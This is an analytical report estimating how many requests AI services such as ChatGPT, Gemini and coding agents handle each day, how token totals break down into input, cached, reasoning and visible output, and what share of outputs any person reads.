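# How many requests AI services handle each day, and how many of the outputs anyone reads

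## What counts as a request, an output and a reading?

Services like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run language models, which are programs that take in text and generate more text in response. People use them by typing questions into an app, and other software uses them too, often dozens of times during one job. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. ChatGPT had a little over 700 million weekly users then, and *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives 1.2 billion for November 2026.

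No company publishes the number of outputs that a person reads. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers how many messages people send, in which languages, and how many of 53 kinds of task they try. It counts a user as active if that person has sent a message in the past seven days. Such data don't distinguish someone who closes the app before the reply arrives from someone who reads every line.

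A person who asks an AI to do something may never see the result, and they can't object to a mistake they haven't noticed. This matters for safety because some people are reassured by AI that acts only when asked, on the assumption that whoever wanted the action can object if it goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues that good oversight does not require a person to approve every action, only to be able to step in when it matters. That is probably right, but it leaves open how many outputs anyone sees.

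### Requests, outputs and tokens

A request is one call to a model, whether a person or a program sends it. The output is whatever the model returns for that call, such as a paragraph of advice, a changed line of code, or a command for another program to run. Programs send their requests through an API (application programming interface) instead of a chat window.

Models process text in tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. A request supplies input tokens (also called prompt tokens), and the model generates output tokens (completion tokens). Both totals include text that few people would think of as part of a conversation. Output includes reasoning tokens, which the model generates while working towards its answer and the user often cannot see. Input includes cached tokens, which the service has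 already processed and reuses at a lower price.

Anthropic's working definition of an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents, though Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition. For counting, the important feature is that an agent works in a loop, making many requests to carry out one human instruction. A tool call is an output that makes a program do something, such as search a folder or run a test.

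### One question and one task

When someone asks a chatbot how long a boiled egg keeps in the fridge, the app combines the question with any earlier messages and the provider's standing instructions, and sends it all to the model as input tokens. The model generates its output one token at a time, and the reply appears on the screen. This counts as one request and one output, which the person who asked presumably looks at. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats an ordinary chatbot request as a single self-contained call.

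Working chatbots no longer quite match this description. If the model searches the web, its first output is a search query. A program runs the search and feeds the results into a second request, and only the second output is an answer. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from several Microsoft 365 products in mid-2026. One user message led to 2.49 model calls on average in Enterprise Chat, the simplest of the products where this could be measured. The software started about 60% of those calls without a new message from the user.

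Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to repair a failing test. The first request contains the instruction and a list of available tools, and the model's output is a command to run the test. The agent software runs it, adds the error message to the accumulated text, and sends all of it back as the second request. The second output is a command to open a file, the third is a command to edit it, and the fourth is a command to run the test again. The test passes, and the fifth output is a short note telling the programmer so. The programmer typed one instruction, but the model received five requests and returned five outputs, four of them meant for software.

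Real tasks run longer on average. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Each instruction led to an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls (a single output can contain more than one tool call). A minority of very long jobs raises those averages. The median instruction needed one further call after the first, while the top tenth needed 20 or more.

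Larger datasets give similar averages. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) sampled a week of traffic from GitHub Copilot's coding agent in June 2026 and found 760.5 million model calls from 95.1 million user instructions, or eight calls per instruction. The agent started 87% of the calls. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs, in which 229,000 prompts led to 2 million tool calls, or close to nine per prompt.

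Some calls are not part of the work itself, such as the auxiliary model calls and safety checks that Chang and colleagues describe around an agent's productive steps. One example is the automated classifier, a program (often a language model) that labels or flags text without a person seeing it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from 14 August new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would run with such a classifier, which uses a few extra tokens for each tool call. The classifier's verdicts are also outputs, and they go to other software.

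These studies use "request" in different senses, so comparing them takes care. Zhu and colleagues use it for the human's instruction. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use it for each call to the model, and so does this report. Their paper, *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studies two weeks of traffic on an agent platform at the Chinese payments company Ant Group.

| Study | Service | Name for the work one instruction sets off | Name for one call to a model | Average calls per unit of work |
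|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arya and colleagues | Microsoft 365 Enterprise Chat | turn | model call | 2.5 |
| Arya and colleagues | Microsoft 365 Deep Research | turn | model call | 9.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | turn | LLM call | 8.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | request | step | 8.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ant Group's agent platform | task | request | 8.2 |

The Copilot and Ant Group averages come from dividing one published total by another. Liu and colleagues also give a per-turn average of 6.6 for Copilot. The median task at Ant Group took only two calls.

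### Why the published units do not add up

OpenAI has reported ChatGPT's use in messages, Google reports tokens per month, and developers' traffic arrives as API calls. These units measure different things, so the figures can't be added directly to get a total for the whole industry.

A person sends a message, and the system may make several model calls in response. On one day in July 2026, Enterprise Chat handled roughly 30 million user messages, which produced about 75 million model calls, according to the Microsoft logs. Adding the two figures would count the same activity twice.

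Token counts measure the length of text, and most of that text is input. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' study sent their agents' models 54.9 billion input tokens and got back 187 million output tokens, nearly 300 to one, because the agent resends the accumulated conversation with every call. A monthly token total is therefore a poor guide to the number of answers unless one also knows the split between input and output and the typical length of an answer. Output tokens can also include text that never leaves the provider. One of OpenAI's older interfaces can generate several candidate answers and return only some of them, and the customer pays for the tokens in all of them.

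Providers also may not know which API calls belong to the same task. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions of agent activity. A thousand calls from one customer could be questions from a thousand people or steps in one long job.

The choice of unit also changes the share that people read. An agent task might take nine requests, about the average in the coding studies, and its user might read all of the closing summary and nothing else. The share read is then 100% if we count finished tasks, but one in nine, or 11%, if we count outputs. If the summary is 500 tokens long and each of the eight tool calls is 200, the user has read 24% of the output tokens. Including input tokens, at the ratio of input to output in Zhu and colleagues' logs, lowers the share to below 0.1%.

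All of these answers are valid, but a percentage means little unless its unit is stated. Finished tasks are the natural unit for measuring whether people receive what they asked for, while outputs are better for measuring whether anyone sees what the software did along the way.

### Who reads, and how closely

An output may be read by the requester, by a reviewer or by nobody. The requester is the person whose instruction led to the output, directly or through an agent. A reviewer is anyone else who looks at the output to check it, such as a colleague approving a code change or a contractor whom the provider pays to inspect conversations. The requester and a reviewer can both read the same output, so the shares of outputs that each reads may overlap and can't simply be added.

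Software analysis doesn't count as reading, however thorough it is, so an output that only software has processed is one that nobody has read. The research behind the 2.5 billion figure drew on more than a million ChatGPT conversations, but AI models classified them and, as United Nations University notes, no human reviewed the raw content.

On the Ant Group platform, 35.8% of tasks began with an automatic trigger rather than a person's message, though someone presumably set up each automation, perhaps weeks before. Many of these jobs repeat at short intervals. Counting each task equally, the median gap between repeats was 5.5 minutes, or about 260 runs a day for a job that never stops. Whoever set it up might look at the results every morning, or only after something breaks. Automatic tasks also tend to be smaller than those people start by hand, so they probably make up a smaller share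 of outputs than of tasks.

An output counts as read once a person has looked at any part of the text. Skimming qualifies, but the text merely appearing on a screen in front of somebody does not. This definition is hard to apply because a service's own logs can usually establish little more than that the text was displayed. Checking an output, for instance by running the code or opening a cited page, is a stricter test than this estimate requires, so a person who reads a wrong answer in full and believes it has still read it.

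The boundary between skimming and full reading is not sharp. The reading researcher Ronald Carver proposed that people have five distinct gears, from memorizing at 138 words a minute to skimming at 450 and scanning for particular words at 650. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) reviewed the evidence and found no support for separate gears, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it.

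Brysbaert's main result supplies a yardstick for how much anyone could read. Across 190 studies with 18,573 participants, adults reading English non-fiction silently averaged 238 words a minute, well short of the 300 that textbooks often quote. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. At three quarters of a word per token,

238 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 317 tokens a minute,

with a range for most adults of about 233 to 400. The figure is for English prose. People reading English as a second language are slower, and the ratio of words to tokens changes from one language to another, which matters for a service like ChatGPT, where over half of active users mainly write in something other than English. Code and commands are not prose either, and 317 is probably generous for them.

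At that speed, an average reader would take about 36 seconds to read the median output on the Ant Group platform, which is 188 tokens long. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, Claude generated a median of 46.8 tokens a second and Codex 33.9, including hidden reasoning. Those rates are between six and nine times the average reader's speed.

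## How many requests and tokens do the major services report?

AI companies rarely publish request counts. The closest substitutes are OpenAI's occasional message counts, Google's monthly token totals and the per-minute rates that both companies give for their APIs.

### ChatGPT's messages

In December 2024, OpenAI said ChatGPT received 1 billion user messages a day and had 300 million weekly users (PYMNTS, 2024). By July 2025, it received 2.5 billion messages a day. Axios first published that figure and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed it to The Verge, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. BGR also reported that about 330 million of those messages came from the United States, which is 13% of the total and nearly one message a day per US resident.

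The study that United Nations University summarised agrees with this. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, gives 18 billion messages a week from 700 million weekly users in July 2025:

18 billion ÷ 7 ≈ 2.57 billion messages a day

18 billion ÷ 700 million ≈ 25.7 messages per user per week

In early August 2025 OpenAI said that daily ChatGPT messages had passed 3 billion, according to a CNBC story quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*. That is a fifth more than the figure of about 2.5 billion daily prompts that OpenAI had confirmed only weeks before, and ChatGPT was not growing fast enough to explain the difference. Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users* gives both figures, the lower one in its list of key points and the higher one in the text below.

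Some of the gap may arise because Chatterji and colleagues counted only individual plans, whereas the 700 million users that OpenAI announced in August included business and education accounts. But OpenAI had only about five million paying business users at the time, and each would have had to send 86 messages every day to account for the missing 430 million daily messages. It seems more likely that 3 billion was the total for a busy weekday and 2.57 billion an average over the whole week.

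| Date | Messages a day | Weekly users | Messages per user per week | Source and scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 billion | 300 million | 23 | OpenAI, through PYMNTS; plans not specified |
| July 2025 | 2.5 billion | not given with the count | – | OpenAI, through BGR; 330 million from the US |
| July 2025 | 2.57 billion | 700 million | 26 | Chatterji and colleagues; individual plans |
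| August 2025 | over 3 billion | about 700 million | 30 | OpenAI, through Slashdot; users on all plans |

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer message count. Its March 2026 funding announcement, OpenAI (2026), reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users but doesn't give the number of messages. *The Work Now Within Reach*, an essay by OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), reports more than one billion weekly users across the company's products, also without a message count. The company certainly has the data, since OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on a sample of messages that runs to September 2026, but that page presents them as topic shares and country rankings.

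Anyone who wants a figure for late 2026 therefore has to extrapolate, and the simplest way is to assume that people still send messages at the July 2025 rate. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion at the end of September, so

25.7 × 1.2 billion ÷ 7 ≈ 4.4 billion messages a day.

With the round one billion users that OpenAI announced in July 2026, the answer would be 3.7 billion.

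The user total is the more reliable of the two inputs, though its scope is a little unclear. OpenAI's July figure covered all of its interfaces, including Codex and ChatGPT Work, a product for longer office tasks, according to AFP in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The September figure may do the same, since OpenAI's recap refers only to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". However, the Chinese technology outlet 三易生活, in *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), attributes the 1.2 billion to ChatGPT and lists more than 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex separately. The difference hardly affects the estimate, which would fall to 4.3 billion if all 35 million were subtracted.

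The estimate of messages per user could be further off. That number rose from 23 a week in December 2024 to about 26 in July 2025, even though the number of users more than doubled and newcomers pulled the average down. The same extrapolation in December 2024 would have given 2.3 billion messages for the following July, about 9% too low. July is also a quiet month for students, and United Nations University reports that about a tenth of messages involve tutoring.

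People also use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI followed a 0.1% sample of individual accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026 and found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. ChatGPT's user base is probably more experienced than it was in mid-2025, because growth has slowed. The number of users grew by 40% in the about four months to August 2025 and by about 70% in the next fourteen months.

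However, ChatGPT has also faced more competition. The measurement company Comscore found that ChatGPT's share of US prompts across seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). ChatGPT's US prompts would have stayed level only if the total for the seven had grown by 40% in those five months. Rijo notes that Comscore disclosed neither the size of its panels nor any margin of error, so the actual drop may be smaller or larger.

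| Assumption about late 2026 | Messages per user per week | Weekly users | Messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of July 2025, with the July 2026 user total | 25.7 | 1 billion | 3.7 billion |
| Rate of December 2024 | 23.3 | 1.2 billion | 4.0 billion |
| Rate of July 2025 | 25.7 | 1.2 billion | 4.4 billion |
| Rate of August 2025 | 30 | 1.2 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Rate of July 2025 plus half | 38.6 | 1.2 billion | 6.6 billion |

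The last row is probably too high, since it is calculated as if the average user had changed as much as a new user does in the first six months. A figure between 4 and 5 billion fits the rest of the evidence.

Arya and colleagues found 2.49 model calls per message in Microsoft's Enterprise Chat. At that rate, 4.4 billion messages would produce about 11 billion requests a day. This estimate is rough because Enterprise Chat is a workplace product, and a teenager asking for help with an essay may trigger fewer searches than an office worker looking for a contract. It also leaves out Codex.

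If ChatGPT's 50% share in the United States, as measured by Comscore, held worldwide, its 4.4 billion messages a day would imply about 9 billion for all chatbots together. I expect the worldwide share to differ, because many people in China use assistants that Americans seldom do, but the total is probably between 4.4 billion and 20 billion.

### Google's tokens

Google does not give investors a comparable count of messages. Its chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that search queries were at an all-time high, but did not say how many there were. Three months later, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google Search, had passed a billion monthly users and that daily users of the Gemini app had tripled in a year. The number of requests cannot be calculated from either statement.

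The broadest measure Google has published is the number of tokens its models process in a month. In the keynote at its I/O developer conference in May 2025, Pichai said the total across Google's products and APIs had risen from 9.7 trillion a year earlier to 480 trillion. That July, he told investors it had passed 980 trillion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* reports that it was 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion) in October. Google reported 3.2 quadrillion in its I/O keynote in May 2026.

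Those figures imply almost fiftyfold growth in the first year and a little under sevenfold in the second. Much of the first jump probably came from Google adding AI to products that people already used. AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, spread from the United States to more than a hundred countries during that year. A search that produced no Gemini output in May 2024 might have produced several paragraphs in May 2025.

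Google separately reports token use by outside customers who use its models through its API. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute for the third quarter of 2025. Rijo's compilation of later announcements lists more than 10 billion a minute in the fourth quarter, 16 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 22 billion in the second, and nearly 32 billion in the third.

The monthly and per-minute figures look unrelated until they share a unit. There are 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month. Google's API rate in May 2026 was 19 billion tokens a minute, which gives

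19 billion × 43,200 ≈ 821 trillion tokens a month,

or about 26% of the 3.2 quadrillion total. This assumes that the total includes API traffic, as Pichai's description of it in 2025 indicates. The same sum for autumn 2025, with 7 billion a minute and 1.3 quadrillion a month, gives 23%. Roughly a quarter of Google's tokens, then, came from customers' software on both occasions, and the other three quarters presumably came from Search, the Gemini app, Workspace and whatever Google runs for itself.

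The API share barely moved while the total more than doubled, so we can use it to estimate the current total. The third-quarter API rate of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute is about 1.4 quadrillion a month, slightly more than Google's entire volume a year before. If that is still between 23% and 26% of the total, Google was processing between 5.4 and 6 quadrillion tokens a month by autumn 2026. This estimate extrapolates from two data points, and it would be too high if the use of coding agents surged among API customers.

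The API figures are also too imprecise to support conclusions that depend on a few percentage points. Alphabet, Google's parent company, described the latest increase as 40% in three months, but a rise from 22 billion to 32 billion is 45%. Rounding could explain the difference, since the true values might be 22.5 billion and 31.5 billion.

A small number of customers account for much of this traffic. In the first quarter of 2026, Pichai reported that 330 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous twelve months, and that 35 of those had reached ten trillion. Together, the 330 must have used at least 645 trillion tokens in the year. By the second quarter, nearly 500 customers had passed a trillion, and more than 2,000 had used over 100 billion.

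### Other providers

OpenAI's API processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, twenty times as many as two years earlier. By the end of March 2026 it processed more than 15 billion a minute, or more than 648 trillion a month, close to the 691 trillion that Google's API handled at about the same time. The OpenAI figure presumably excludes ChatGPT's tokens, since OpenAI presents the API as a business separate from the chatbot. It is less clear whether the figure includes Codex.

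The PYMNTS article shows why token counts need a common unit. Its headline puts OpenAI ahead of Google in consumer token use, but it compares OpenAI's 6 billion tokens a minute with Google's 1.3 quadrillion a month. At that rate, OpenAI's API handles 259 trillion a month, a fifth of Google's total. These figures still don't show which company was ahead, because OpenAI's covers only developers, while Google's covers nearly everything it does with AI.

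Microsoft has given a quarterly figure, and Chinese sources have given daily ones. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in April 2025 that the company had processed more than 100 trillion tokens in the first three months of that year, half of them in March. China's National Data Administration put the whole country's use at more than 30 trillion tokens a day at the end of June 2025. That is about 900 trillion a month, close to what Google alone was handling. By that December, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reporting more than 50 trillion a day for its Doubao models, which exceeded the national total from June.

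OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies, handled 28 trillion tokens a week in 2026. It is small compared with the other services, but it reports on the popularity of other companies' models, not its own.

| Date | Service and scope | Figure as reported | Trillion tokens per 30-day month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Google, products and APIs | 9.7 trillion a month | 9.7 | Pichai's I/O keynote, May 2025 |
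| May 2025 | Google, products and APIs | 480 trillion a month | 480 | Pichai's I/O keynote, May 2025 |
| July 2025 | Google, products and APIs | 980 trillion a month | 980 | Pichai's remarks to investors |
| October 2025 | Google, products and APIs | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 1,300 | PYMNTS |
| May 2026 | Google, products and APIs | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 3,200 | I/O keynote, May 2026 |
| Q3 2025 | Google, customers' API use | 7 billion a minute | 302 | Google |
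| Q4 2025 | Google, customers' API use | over 10 billion a minute | 432 | Rijo |
| Q1 2026 | Google, customers' API use | over 16 billion a minute | 691 | Pichai |
| May 2026 | Google, API use | 19 billion a minute | 821 | I/O keynote, May 2026 |
| Q2 2026 | Google, model APIs | about 22 billion a minute | 950 | Pichai |
| Q3 2026 | Google, model APIs | nearly 32 billion a minute | 1,382 | Rijo |
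| October 2025 | OpenAI, API | 6 billion a minute | 259 | PYMNTS |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, APIs | over 15 billion a minute | 648 | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Microsoft | 50 trillion in the month | 50 | Nadella's remarks to investors |
| June 2025 | China, all providers | over 30 trillion a day | 900 | National Data Administration |
| December 2025 | ByteDance, Doubao models | over 50 trillion a day | 1,500 | ByteDance |
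| 2026 | OpenRouter, all models | 28 trillion a week | 120 | OpenRouter |

Counts of requests in the strict sense come mostly from research papers. Liu and colleagues' week of Copilot traffic averaged about 109 million calls a day. That is more than Enterprise Chat's 75 million, but only about 1% of the roughly 11 billion that ChatGPT may handle. Because coding agents resend so much text, they can account for a much larger share of the world's tokens than of its requests.

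Individual users can add substantially to token totals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told business customers in June 2026 that the company's heaviest internal user consumes about 100 billion tokens a month (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month*). That rate would amount to 1.2 trillion tokens a year, above the threshold Pichai uses to identify Google Cloud's largest customers. IT之家's fuller account of the same event, *奥尔特曼：OpenAI内部有人每月用掉约1000亿个词元* (2026), mentions a screenshot posted by Peter Steinberger, creator of the agent software OpenClaw, showing 603 billion tokens in 30 days.

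### Two routes to a world total

OpenRouter estimates that it carries about 1% of all inference (running AI models in response to requests). It handles 28 trillion tokens a week, or about 120 trillion a month, so the world total would be about 12 quadrillion tokens a month.

The bank Goldman Sachs supplies another route. It has forecast that token use will multiply by 24 and reach 120 quadrillion a month. Dividing one by the other gives a starting point of

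120 quadrillion ÷ 24 = 5 quadrillion tokens a month.

One of these figures is more than twice the other, but a few months of growth could explain the gap. Google's total grew two and a half times between October 2025 and May 2026. If the Goldman baseline describes the start of 2026 and OpenRouter's estimate describes the middle, the two may be consistent.

Google reported 3.2 quadrillion tokens for May 2026, OpenAI reported 0.65 quadrillion for its API in March, and ByteDance reported 1.5 quadrillion for December 2025. Together these come to about 5.3 quadrillion, which exceeds the Goldman baseline even though two of the three figures were out of date by May. The total is a minimum because it leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and everyone who runs a model on their own machines.

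ChatGPT's monthly token count depends on the average length of a message, including the earlier conversation and instructions that the app adds. At 4.4 billion messages a day, every 1,000 tokens per message adds 0.13 quadrillion tokens a month. At a few thousand tokens per message, ChatGPT's total would be in the same range as that of OpenAI's API in March, and still well below Google's.

So 5 quadrillion is too low for late 2026. The figure of 12 quadrillion is plausible, but it assumes that OpenRouter handles 1% of all inference, a number so round that it may be a rough guess. If the real share is 2%, the total is 6 quadrillion, and if it is 0.5%, the total is 24 quadrillion. It is also unclear whether OpenRouter counts the AI Overviews that Google generates for its own search pages as part of all inference. Google's extrapolated 5.4 to 6 quadrillion would be nearly half of a 12 quadrillion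 total, which is possible but seems high given the volume from ByteDance, OpenAI and others. I'd put the total somewhere between 8 and 20 quadrillion tokens a month, though it could fall outside that range.

Altman's remarks imply a much smaller total. He said that OpenAI's top user six and a half years earlier consumed 100,000 tokens a month, and that this is now roughly the average for each person in the world. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to 0.8 quadrillion tokens a month. Google alone reported four times as much the month before he spoke. Altman may have meant only OpenAI's services, in which case 0.8 quadrillion is not far from the 0.65 quadrillion its API had reached by March. If he meant all services worldwide, the figure is too low by a factor of about ten.

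A total of 12 quadrillion tokens a month is 400 trillion a day, or nearly 50,000 for every person alive. Converting that into requests requires the average length of a request, which no provider publishes for its whole service. If the average request used 10,000 tokens, counting input and output, the world's models would handle 40 billion requests a day. At 50,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a coding agent late in a long job, they would handle 8 billion, less than the rough figure for ChatGPT alone. The average for all services is therefore probably closer to 10,000 tokens, or even lower.

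### Why companies choose these figures

Google's token counts appear mainly in speeches to investors and developers. The graphic accompanying Pichai's second-quarter remarks showed API tokens per minute alongside revenue growth rates, and Pichai presented demand for tokens as "a sign of momentum and rapid adoption". Token counts suit that purpose because Google's API volume more than quadrupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the Gemini app's monthly users rose by 54%.

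Companies can also stop reporting a measure when it suits them. Pichai gave no user total for the Gemini app in his first-quarter remarks. The total had been more than 750 million the quarter before, and Google reported it again in July, at 950 million. In his remarks for both quarters, Pichai gave the API rate but not the monthly total for all of Google's products. Rijo points out that the third-quarter documents omit the app's daily use, paying subscribers and revenue. Any of these would be a better measure than monthly users of how much people depend on the app.

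OpenAI has moved from absolute numbers to relative ones. It published its daily message count in December 2024 and August 2025, both times alongside a record user count. In 2026 Friar reported that people send roughly 50% more messages a day after six months, with a chart that uses each person's first 28 days as the baseline. This shows the direction of usage but not the total number of messages. OpenAI has ordinary commercial reasons to withhold the total, since a rival who knew its message volume and revenue could work out a good deal about its costs per message and its margins.

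Investors may see rising token totals as growth, but customers have to pay for those tokens. Altman said in June 2026 that nobody had worried about the cost of AI at the beginning of the year and that it had since become a huge issue. IT之家 adds that Amazon had closed an internal leaderboard of token use and that Uber had introduced limits. The following month, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) argued that customers "do not buy tokens for their own sake" and should judge AI by the cost of a successful outcome. OpenAI had cut the price of one of its models by 80% the day before. The argument is reasonable, and it also suits OpenAI now that customers are paying more attention to what they spend.

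Nobody outside the companies audits these volumes. Financial audits don't normally cover usage figures in a chief executive's speech, and an auditor would have no standard to apply. Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, so the same paragraph can produce different counts at Google and OpenAI. Each company also decides whether to include cached input, its own employees' use or the classifiers that run in the background. A token total is closer to a measure of computing effort than of answers delivered.

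Fabrication is probably not the main risk with Google's figures, because its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly listed and investors can sue over misleading statements. Customers provide a further check on API volumes, since they pay by the token and can compare their bills with their own logs. The total for all of Google's products has no such check. It includes summaries above search results, which nobody is billed for, and only Google knows how many tokens they use.

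## How much of a token count is text that someone could read?

The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* calls the monthly total that Google announced in October 2025 "mostly window dressing". It argues that tokens measure computing effort, which can rise even if people ask no more questions. It cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. Even typing "Hi" can set off dozens of steps. Images, audio and video probably add to the total too, though Google doesn't list them separately.

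The objection is sound, but the totals are still useful. They show how fast the load on data centres is growing, and they give an upper limit on how much text the models write. A reader who knows what share of the total is output can estimate the actual amount.

### Input and output

Most of the public evidence on that share comes from OpenRouter. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. They had access only to metadata, such as each request's time, model, and input and output token counts, and not to the text itself. Their topic labels came from an automated classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of prompts and responses.

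By late 2025 the average prompt had grown to just over 6,000 tokens, from about 1,500 in early 2024. The average completion had grown from about 150 tokens to 400. That gives an output share of

400 ÷ (6,000 + 400) ≈ 6%.

Aubakirova and colleagues also report an average of 5,400 tokens for prompt and completion together. This does not quite match their other averages, perhaps because the figures cover different periods. If the total is 5,400, output is 7% of it. Programming caused most of the growth in prompts, and coding requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens.

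Requests have become much longer since then. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests between December 2025 and November 2026, an average of about 15,000 tokens per request. If that average held everywhere, a world total of 12 quadrillion tokens a month would come from about 27 billion requests a day.

### Why agents resend so much text

A model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so every call an agent makes has to carry the whole history again. Suppose the instructions and the list of tools come to 10,000 tokens and each step adds another 1,000, of which the model wrote 200 and the tools returned 800. The input for call number *k* is then

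10,000 + 1,000 × (*k* − 1) tokens,

and the input for a job of *n* calls is

10,000*n* + 1,000 × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 tokens.

The longer an agent works on a job, the less useful its token count is for estimating how much it wrote. A job of 50 calls uses 1.725 million input tokens and produces 10,000 output tokens, which is 0.6% of the total. A job of 100 calls produces 20,000 output tokens but uses 5.95 million input tokens, so the output share falls to 0.3%.

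In the job of 50 calls, only 59,000 of the 1.725 million input tokens appear for the first time, and the other 97% are repeats. For example, the 200 tokens that the model wrote in the first step are counted 50 times, once as output and 49 times as input.

Services cache most of these repeats. *Cache is Crucial* (2026), by OpenRouter's head of data, Peter Walker, reports that cached input made up just under 90% of the tokens that agents used in September 2026. Most of the rest was fresh input, and about 1% was output, including reasoning. Of the tokens that people used, around 12% were output, and the majority were still fresh input.

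Caching also makes token totals a less accurate measure of work, because a cached token takes much less computation than a new one. Prices give some idea of the difference. At the October 2026 rates for Claude Sonnet 5, a million agent tokens cost about $0.51 if 87% are cached input, 12% are fresh input and 1% are output. Without caching, they would cost $2.08. The output costs $0.10, about a fifth of the total with caching.

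### A 52-minute coding session

In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked Codex to build a video game about raccoons carrying out a heist, using a premise that an older model had written four years earlier. He chose a setting that makes heavy use of sub-agents, which are further agents that the main one starts and supervises. Codex worked for 52 minutes and used 700,700 fresh input tokens, 32.5 million cached tokens and 148,000 output tokens:

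148,000 ÷ 33,348,700 ≈ 0.4%.

Even that sliver is a lot to read. At the average speed for English prose,

148,000 ÷ 317 ≈ 467 minutes,

or nearly eight hours. Codex wrote about 2,850 tokens a minute, nine times as fast as an average adult reads, so a person trying to follow along would have fallen behind in the first minute. The session would have cost $23.28 at API prices.

Each raccoon in the game had one giant eyeball floating over its head, which Codex had missed even though it reviewed screenshots as it worked. Willison asked why the raccoons had huge black spheres on them, then told Codex to fix the problem, and it did. Nobody had to read any of the 148,000 tokens to find this bug because it was obvious to anyone who opened the game, but a mistake in how the game stores a player's data would not have been obvious to them.

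The session's proportions are close to those in Zhu and colleagues' logs.

| Traffic | Cached input | Fresh input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average OpenRouter request, late 2025 | 94%, cached and fresh together | – | 6% |
| OpenRouter, people, September 2026 | under half | over half | about 12% |
| OpenRouter, agents, September 2026 | just under 90% | about 10% | about 1% |
| Willison's Codex session, August 2026 | 97.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
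| Zhu and colleagues' coding logs | 99.7%, cached and fresh together | – | 0.3% |

### Reasoning, commands and copies

Part of the output is hidden reasoning. Aubakirova and colleagues count reasoning tokens as part of the completion and attribute most of the growth in completion length to them. They don't publish the split, but their averages allow a rough estimate. In early 2024 OpenAI had not yet released its first reasoning model, so nearly all of the 150 tokens in an average completion were probably visible. If reasoning explains at least half of the 250 tokens added since then, 125 to 250 of the 400 tokens are reasoning and 150 to 275 are visible. The visible part is then 2% to 4% of the whole request and takes an average reader 28 to 52 seconds to read.

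More than half of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025 went through reasoning models. That figure includes prompts and final answers as well as reasoning, so reasoning itself may have been less than half of all tokens.

Another share of the output is commands to other software. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* reports figures from OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, for one family of leading models. About 55% of requests called for tools, and the model used them in 83% of those cases, so 46% of all completions ended in a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its settings. A programmer could read it but would seldom have a reason to.

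Counting tool calls does not cleanly separate text for people from text for programs. A model may write "I'll check the tests next" before it issues a command, and many coding tools show that remark to the user. An output without any tool call may still go straight to software. For example, a mail program may use a model to check whether a message is spam, then file the message based on the model's one-word answer.

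Some output also duplicates text that already exists. Willison relays a 404 Media report on leaked recordings of a meeting at the consulting firm Accenture, where staff discussed what was driving up token use. One cause was converting PDF files to Markdown, a plain-text format that models handle easily. If the model writes out the converted text, a long file yields thousands of output tokens, even though people can read the same text in the PDF.

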